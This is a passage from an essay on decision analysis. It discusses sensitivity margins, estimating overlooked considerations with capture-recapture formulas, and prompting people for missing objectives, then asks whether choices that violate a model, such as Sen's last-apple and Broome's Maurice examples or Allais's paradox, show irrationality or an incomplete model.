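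| Worth of crossing an open bridge | 100 | 55.6 |
| Worth of arriving at a closed bridge | 0 | −400 |
| Worth of taking the road | 50 | 90 |

The driver can use this table without knowing what the model leaves out. A race, a burst water main or a police cordon would affect the decision only by changing the chance that the bridge is open, so none of them matters unless it lowers that chance below 0.5. The table has an advantage here over the same-decision probability, which covers only the variables in the model.

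The margin also shows how strong the missing evidence would have to be. The driver's odds that the bridge is open are 9 to 1, so the omitted facts would bring them below even only if they were more than nine times as likely with the bridge closed as with it open. In the driver's model, a marathon today is certain if the bridge is closed and has probability 0.15/0.9 = 1/6 if it is open, so news of a marathon is six times as likely if the bridge is closed. By the same reasoning, news that the route crosses the bridge is three times as likely if the bridge is closed. Neither fact is strong enough on its own, but the two together are impossible if the bridge is open, so learning both would overturn any margin.

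The result can reassure an agent only if the agent can judge how far the inputs might plausibly move. People judge this badly. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which people gave a range they thought had a 98 per cent chance of containing some true value. The value fell outside the range in 20 to 50 per cent of cases, instead of 2 per cent. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range intended to have an even chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. A driver who says the chance that the bridge is open couldn't possibly be below 0.7 may also be setting too narrow a range.

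Varying one input at a time can also miss a reversal. Suppose the chance that the bridge is open is really 0.7, crossing it is worth 80, and the road is worth 60. Each figure is at most halfway from its original value to its break-even value. But the bridge is now worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, so the road is better. An analyst can vary several inputs together, but this takes more calculation and more judgements about which combinations are plausible.

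A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows how inputs can move together. Slovic and colleagues explain that the plant had five emergency cooling systems, but the electrical cables controlling its safety systems were not kept apart, so one fire damaged all five. A calculation that varied each system's reliability separately could have made the plant look very safe.

An omitted act is even harder to cover, because it has no input to vary. The table shows that the road would have to be worth 90 to match the bridge, but nothing in it would lead the driver to think of a ferry worth 95.

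### Estimating what two lists have missed

Two people who list considerations independently can estimate how many they have both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a pond. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what fraction of a later catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer of a decision model lists 12 considerations and another lists 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If that is also the fraction of all the considerations that the second reviewer found, then 10 is two thirds of the total, and the total is 15. In general, if the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ items and share $m$, the estimate is

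$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{12\times 10}{8}=15.$$

The reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different considerations, so they have missed an estimated one. This estimate is rough because the lists are so short. If they had shared 7 items instead of 8, the estimated total would have been about 17, with two missing.

Software engineers have used the formula in inspections. Two people separately read the same code or design document and note the defects they find. The formula then estimates how many defects remain, which helps the team decide whether to inspect the document again. The team may later learn whether the estimate was right, because missed defects can cause failures in use, whereas a driver who never hears of the ferry gets no such feedback.

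The formula assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find an item whether or not the other finds it. This fails if some items are easy for everybody and others are hard for everybody. Suppose there are 40 items, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of finding each easy item and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer lists 16 + 2 = 18 items, and 20 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.1² = 13 appear on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of about 18 × 18 / 13 ≈ 25. Together the reviewers have found 23 different items, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had missed 17.

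The error is in the same direction whenever the items differ in difficulty and both reviewers find the same ones hard. If each reviewer finds item $i$ with probability $p_i$, and there are $N$ items, the estimate is typically close to

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}\le N,$$

and it equals $N$ only if every $p_i$ is the same. Items that neither reviewer could ever find have $p_i=0$. They add nothing to either sum, so the estimate would be the same if there were none of them or a million.

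The other data that Bond and colleagues published allow a test of this. One of them, Ralph Keeney, interviewed twelve executives at the technology company Seagate to identify the objectives of its new software business. Together they named 39 objectives, and the average executive named 14, or 36 per cent. In the published table of who named what, two executives' lists had an average of 5.6 objectives in common, and the product of their lengths averaged about 199. A typical pair would therefore have estimated the total at about 199/5.6, or 35 to 36. That estimate is useful, because the pair had found only about 23 objectives between them, but it is too low, because the twelve together had found 39.

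Even twelve lists can all omit the same kind of objective. Only one executive named any objective concerning the company's contribution to society, although Keeney had prompted them about society as well as customers and shareholders. If that executive had been away, the category would have been missing, and no one could have told from the other eleven lists. The executives all worked for the same company and talked to the same interviewer, which made them more likely to omit the same things.

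Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds reduces this problem, but it can make the estimated total far too high if their lists barely overlap, as a driver's and a pharmacist's might. The estimate also depends on which items the reviewers treat as the same. If they count "race" and "road closures" as a match, the overlap goes up and the estimated total goes down.

At best, a modeller can use the estimate to judge whether a further search is likely to find much. The estimate does not identify the missing considerations or measure how much they matter. Even if it is correct that only one is missing, that one could change the verdict.

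### Prompting people to look again

A more direct approach is to ask people to search for what they have missed. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, first asked why people's lists are incomplete. They had 94 students list their objectives in choosing a poster for their room, then tick others on a list of 36 and explain why they had missed them. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 36 per cent said they had not thought hard enough, and 49 per cent said they had concentrated on only a few aspects of the choice.

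Both explanations fit what psychologists know about memory. People tend to recall things in groups, so thinking of one objective brings related ones to mind, but moving to another group takes effort. A student who starts with what an internship pays may never consider whether they would enjoy the work. Giving people the name of a group can help them recall its members, and so can asking them to try again. In a 1966 experiment, Endel Tulving had people learn a list of 36 words. Some reread the list after each attempt to recall it, while others had to make three attempts before rereading it. Both groups took about the same time to learn the list, partly because people recalled words on later attempts that they had missed earlier.

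Bond and colleagues then tested several prompts in three experiments. The two that worked best were giving people the names of categories of objectives, and challenging them to add more objectives while warning them that important ones were missing. Both increased the number of objectives that people listed without lowering their quality. Sample objectives, and a challenge without the warning, helped less. The lack of a warning may help explain the results of the earlier internship study, in which students thought about their objectives for a week but nobody told them that their lists were incomplete.

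This is good evidence that a modeller should not stop at the first list. But the experiments measured objectives, and people may find it harder to recall missing facts or acts. A longer list can still be incomplete, and the success of a prompt does not show how much is still missing. Somebody must also think of the categories. The researchers' list for the first MBA study left out several objectives that students then wrote in, and the researchers had to add "school ranking" before the next study.

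Past mistakes are one source of categories. Slovic and colleagues list causes of disaster that experts have overlooked, such as human error, slow cumulative effects, and failures that strike several supposedly independent systems at once. The list also includes people's responses to safety measures. Dams and levees, for example, make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly damage can increase. A modeller could turn each of these into a question. The question "What are other people doing in town today?" might well have reminded the driver of the marathon.

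Prompts can also mislead, because merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of recombinant DNA research, where scientists drew attention to remote risks of contamination and soon regretted it. The tendency to give each cause an equal share adds to the problem, since every new heading takes some probability from the others. The driver could limit this by first estimating the total chance of a closure and then dividing it among the causes. But then adding the marathon could not raise the total, so the driver has to ask, for each new cause, whether the original estimate had allowed for it.

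## When a choice contradicts the model, is the agent irrational or the model incomplete?

People also model each other's decisions. An employer might model the driver's choices much as an economist models a shopper's. If the driver does something the model rules out, the driver may have made a mistake, or the employer may have left out something the driver knew or cared about.

### The last apple

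Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his example of a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two.

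An observer who describes the options only as fruit will find these choices contradictory, because one suggests that she prefers an apple to nothing and the other suggests the reverse. She has broken the basic condition that someone who picks an option from a longer list should also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, proves that a person who picks exactly one option from each list satisfies this condition exactly when a single ranking of the options would produce all the choices, so no ranking of "apple" and "nothing" can produce both of hers.

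The conflict disappears if the observer describes what she would be doing:

| Basket | Options described as fruit | Options described more fully | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | an apple, nothing | taking the last apple, taking nothing | taking nothing |
| Two apples | an apple, another apple, nothing | taking one of two apples, taking nothing | taking one of two apples |

A person might prefer taking an apple to taking nothing when there are two apples, but prefer taking nothing when only one is left. These preferences seem contradictory if the model describes her options only as "an apple" or "nothing", because that description leaves out her wish to be polite.

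Bossert and Suzumura instead keep describing the options as fruit but add a list of the choices that a norm forbids. The guest's ranking has to explain only her choices among the options that remain. This still rules out some behaviour. Suppose the norm is never to take the last piece of fruit. If she takes an apple from a basket of two apples and a pear, but takes the pear when there is also an orange, the norm does not explain the switch. However, Bossert and Suzumura put no limit on what a norm may forbid, so an observer could always invent a norm against taking a pear when there is no orange.

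### When an option is evidence

In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She does not want the cocaine, but the offer reverses her choice between tea and staying at home because she learns something about her host from it.

Suppose tea in a house without cocaine is worth 10 to her, tea in a house with it is worth −20, and staying at home is worth 0. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the host keeps cocaine, going has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so she accepts. The offer of cocaine raises that chance to 100 per cent and lowers the expected utility of going to −20, so she stays at home. Her utilities have not changed, but she has learned something about the host. An observer who leaves the host's habits out of the model will mistake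 this learning for inconsistency.

The driver's employer could make the same mistake. Suppose the driver takes the road when the only routes are the road and the bridge, but takes the bridge on days when a ferry is also running. If high winds both stop the ferry and close the bridge to vans, a running ferry is evidence that the bridge is open. An employer who doesn't know this could think the ferry is irrelevant to the choice because the driver never takes it.

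### Broome's argument

Redescription resolves these cases so easily that it might resolve any case. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences are circular, so they seem irrational. Maurice replies that staying at home makes him look like a coward only when he is turning down mountaineering, so he treats it as two different options. He can then rank all his options without a circle, from best to worst: staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

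Anyone could use this defence for any choices. An observer could label each option with the list it appears on, so that "Rome" becomes "Rome when the only alternative is home". Ten holidays can form 1,023 lists, which gives 5,120 labelled options. No labelled option appears on two lists, so no choice can conflict with another, and even someone who picked holidays by rolling dice would count as consistent.

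Broome concludes that there must be a rule about when outcomes count as different, and proposes that they do only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward is no reason to prefer one way of staying at home to another, Maurice has only three options and his preferences are irrational.

This is a problem for people who agree with David Hume that no preference is irrational by itself, and that rationality requires only that preferences fit together. They cannot accept Broome's rule, because it forbids certain preferences whatever else the person prefers. Broome argues that without a rule of this kind, the requirement that preferences fit together rules out no choice a person could actually make.

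*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an objection to Broome's rule from the philosopher James Dreier. An observer might think of a good reason for a choice that was not the person's own reason. If the guest left the last apple because she was confused, politeness does not make her choice consistent. On this view, two outcomes count as different only if the person prefers one of them. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the rules they consider, but it requires an observer to find out what the person prefers.

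### What the theory takes for granted

Defenders of the Humean view can reply that decision theory starts from a description of the problem and assumes that it includes everything that matters to the agent. On this view, the theory was never meant to settle which outcomes are the same. If Maurice cares only about where he goes, the description with three options is complete and his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about looking brave, the complete description has four options. Decision theory can assess his preferences under either description, but deciding which one fits Maurice would require a separate theory of how to represent decisions.

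The axioms can sometimes show that a detail is unnecessary. For example, someone betting on the colour of a ball may like a warm room, but if the room is equally warm whatever they choose, its temperature cannot affect the decision. But the axioms cannot show that a detail is missing, because they apply only to what the description already includes.

This reply seems right, but it makes every accusation of inconsistency conditional on the description being sufficient. Someone who calls Maurice irrational assumes that it is, and an observer usually knows less than the agent about what the agent cares about.

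Sometimes the assumption is reasonable. Rubinstein describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. In one version, people could save 200 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose to save the 200. In the other, they could let 400 die for certain or take a two-thirds chance that everyone would die, and 78 per cent took the chance. If people understood that saving 200 meant losing the other 400, the two versions offered them the same options. It is hard to believe that anyone would defend caring about the difference between "200 saved" and "400 dead", although an observer could still call them different outcomes.

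### Testing a redescription

Baccelli and Mongin suggest working out what else would follow if a redescription were true. They apply this to Allais's problem, in which many people prefer A to B but also prefer C to D, contrary to expected utility theory. One draw from 100 numbered balls can settle all four gambles:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
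| **B** | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| **C** | $5 million | nothing | nothing |
| **D** | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |

A common defence of these preferences is that getting nothing is worse with B than with C, because someone who chose B would regret giving up a certain million. Getting nothing would then be a different outcome in each gamble, and the two preferences would no longer conflict.

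But people who feel regret should also feel it when they miss the $5 million. Suppose the three prizes have utilities 0, 2 and 3. Someone who chooses A over B misses out on 1 unit of utility if one of the first ten balls is drawn, while someone who chooses B misses out on 2 if ball 11 is drawn. A person who wants to minimise the worst possible regret should therefore choose A. D and C differ on these balls exactly as A and B do, so the same person should choose D, but most people choose C.

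Baccelli and Mongin find that a theory of disappointment better reproduces the choices. Disappointment comes from comparing a prize with what the same gamble would have paid if another ball had come up. But that theory violates the axiom the redescription was meant to save. Schwarz would still prefer to keep the expected utility rule and look for suitable constraints on the utilities.

### Consistent but unreasonable

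An agent whose choices never conflict may still be irrational. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, give the example of someone who starts out assigning zero probability to smoking being harmful. No evidence can change that probability, so this person can go on smoking without violating an axiom. Gilboa and colleagues argue that rational beliefs must also fit the available evidence. The forgetful driver's probabilities were consistent too, so an employer who checked only for contradictions would have found nothing wrong.

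They also argue that violating an axiom can be reasonable. Suppose someone would rather bet on either side of a fair coin than on either party winning a presidential election six years from now. If only two parties can win, no probabilities fit these preferences, because each party would need a chance below one half and the two chances must add up to 1.

To show her that she has also broken one of Savage's axioms, we would have to combine the coin and the election into four states, such as "heads and a Democrat". These states allow 16 win-or-lose bets, but she was considering only four of them. She might follow the demonstration and still decide that breaking the axiom is less irrational than inventing a precise probability for the election. In that case, her choice contradicts the model because the model requires a number that her evidence does not support, not because she made a mistake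 or the observer overlooked one of her aims.

### Choosing "as if"

Economists often say that people need only behave as if they followed the model. Rubinstein's example is a shopper who spends a fixed share of her budget on one good and the rest on another. If she spends 30 per cent on the first good, she buys the same quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$ as someone who maximises the utility function $x_1^{0.3}x_2^{0.7}$, even if she is only following a habit.

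A satisficer can also look like a maximiser. An employer who reads applications in alphabetical order and hires the first acceptable candidate would hire the same person if some of the others withdrew. These choices satisfy the condition that the guest broke, although the employer may have left most of the applications unread. An observer therefore cannot infer that an agent considered everything in the model just because the agent's choices fit it perfectly. Choices can also stop fitting the model without any change in what the agent wants. If the employer starts from the end of the alphabet when the list is long, a few withdrawals may change who gets the job.

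Some psychologists use the same defence for models that would take too long to calculate. They point out that birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, reply that this does not help if the model is intractable, because probably no process, conscious or unconscious, can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Evolution or learning might store some answers in advance, but people face too many new situations for either to store every answer.

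A fast rule of thumb must give different answers from the model in infinitely many cases, so if people use one, the model is wrong about what they choose as well as how they think. Approximation often fails too, because for many of these problems it is just as hard to compute an answer that is guaranteed to be close. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, had already recommended revising the model instead of appealing to heuristics.

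The later paper explains how to do this with a model that covers only the situations a person normally meets, much as a bird flies well in ordinary weather but not in every possible storm. Within that range the problem may be easy, and it does no harm to say that people choose as if they followed the general model. Outside it, their choices must depart from the general model somewhere, and the observer should not call them irrational for failing to do what no agent could. This does not excuse mistakes in small problems. For example, once the driver has the right probabilities, comparing the two routes takes only a few multiplications.

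### Telling a mistake from an omission

An observer can explain any single choice by supposing the agent liked that option best. Even a long record of choices will fit many different models, so a better test is to predict new choices. The employer might suspect that the driver takes the bridge on ferry days because of the wind, or because an extra route is confusing. On a calm day when the ferry is in for repairs, the first explanation predicts the bridge and the second predicts the road. The employer has to choose an explanation before seeing what the driver does, since otherwise a further redescription could fit either result.

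Similar patterns of choice can have different causes. Rubinstein describes an experiment in which people chose between three holidays. The first was seven days in Paris and four in London, and the second was four in Paris and seven in London. When the third was six days in Paris and three in London, people tended to choose the first. When it was three in Paris and six in London, they tended to choose the second. As with the cocaine, an unwanted option affected the choice, but it is hard to see how the third holiday could have given anyone information about Paris or London. Rubinstein's explanation is that people look for reasons to choose an option, and one reason to choose a holiday is that it is clearly better than another on the list.

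Observers can also ask agents what they knew and cared about. This would probably work with the guest, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it would work for Allais's problem, because few people have a view on whether getting nothing with B is a different outcome from getting nothing with C. The wording and timing of the question also matter. If asked afterwards, the forgetful driver would truthfully say that they had known the route of the race. Asking the driver to list the relevant considerations before setting off would be more informative.

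Finally, the observer can point out the inconsistency and see what the agent does. Savage changed his answers to Allais's problem, which suggests he thought he had made a mistake. The guest would presumably keep her choices and explain about the last apple. But someone may keep a choice for a bad reason. Rubinstein gave his students two versions of the same pair of lotteries, one of which made it obvious which lottery was better. Some good students who had mistakenly chosen the worse lottery in the other version chose it again in this one. This made their choices consistent, and they defended it by pointing out that the two versions were equivalent.

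A change of mind can be ambiguous too. The forgetful driver and the driver who had never heard of the marathon would both turn round when told that it crosses the bridge. Only the first had overlooked something already known, but the employer could not tell the two apart by watching them turn.
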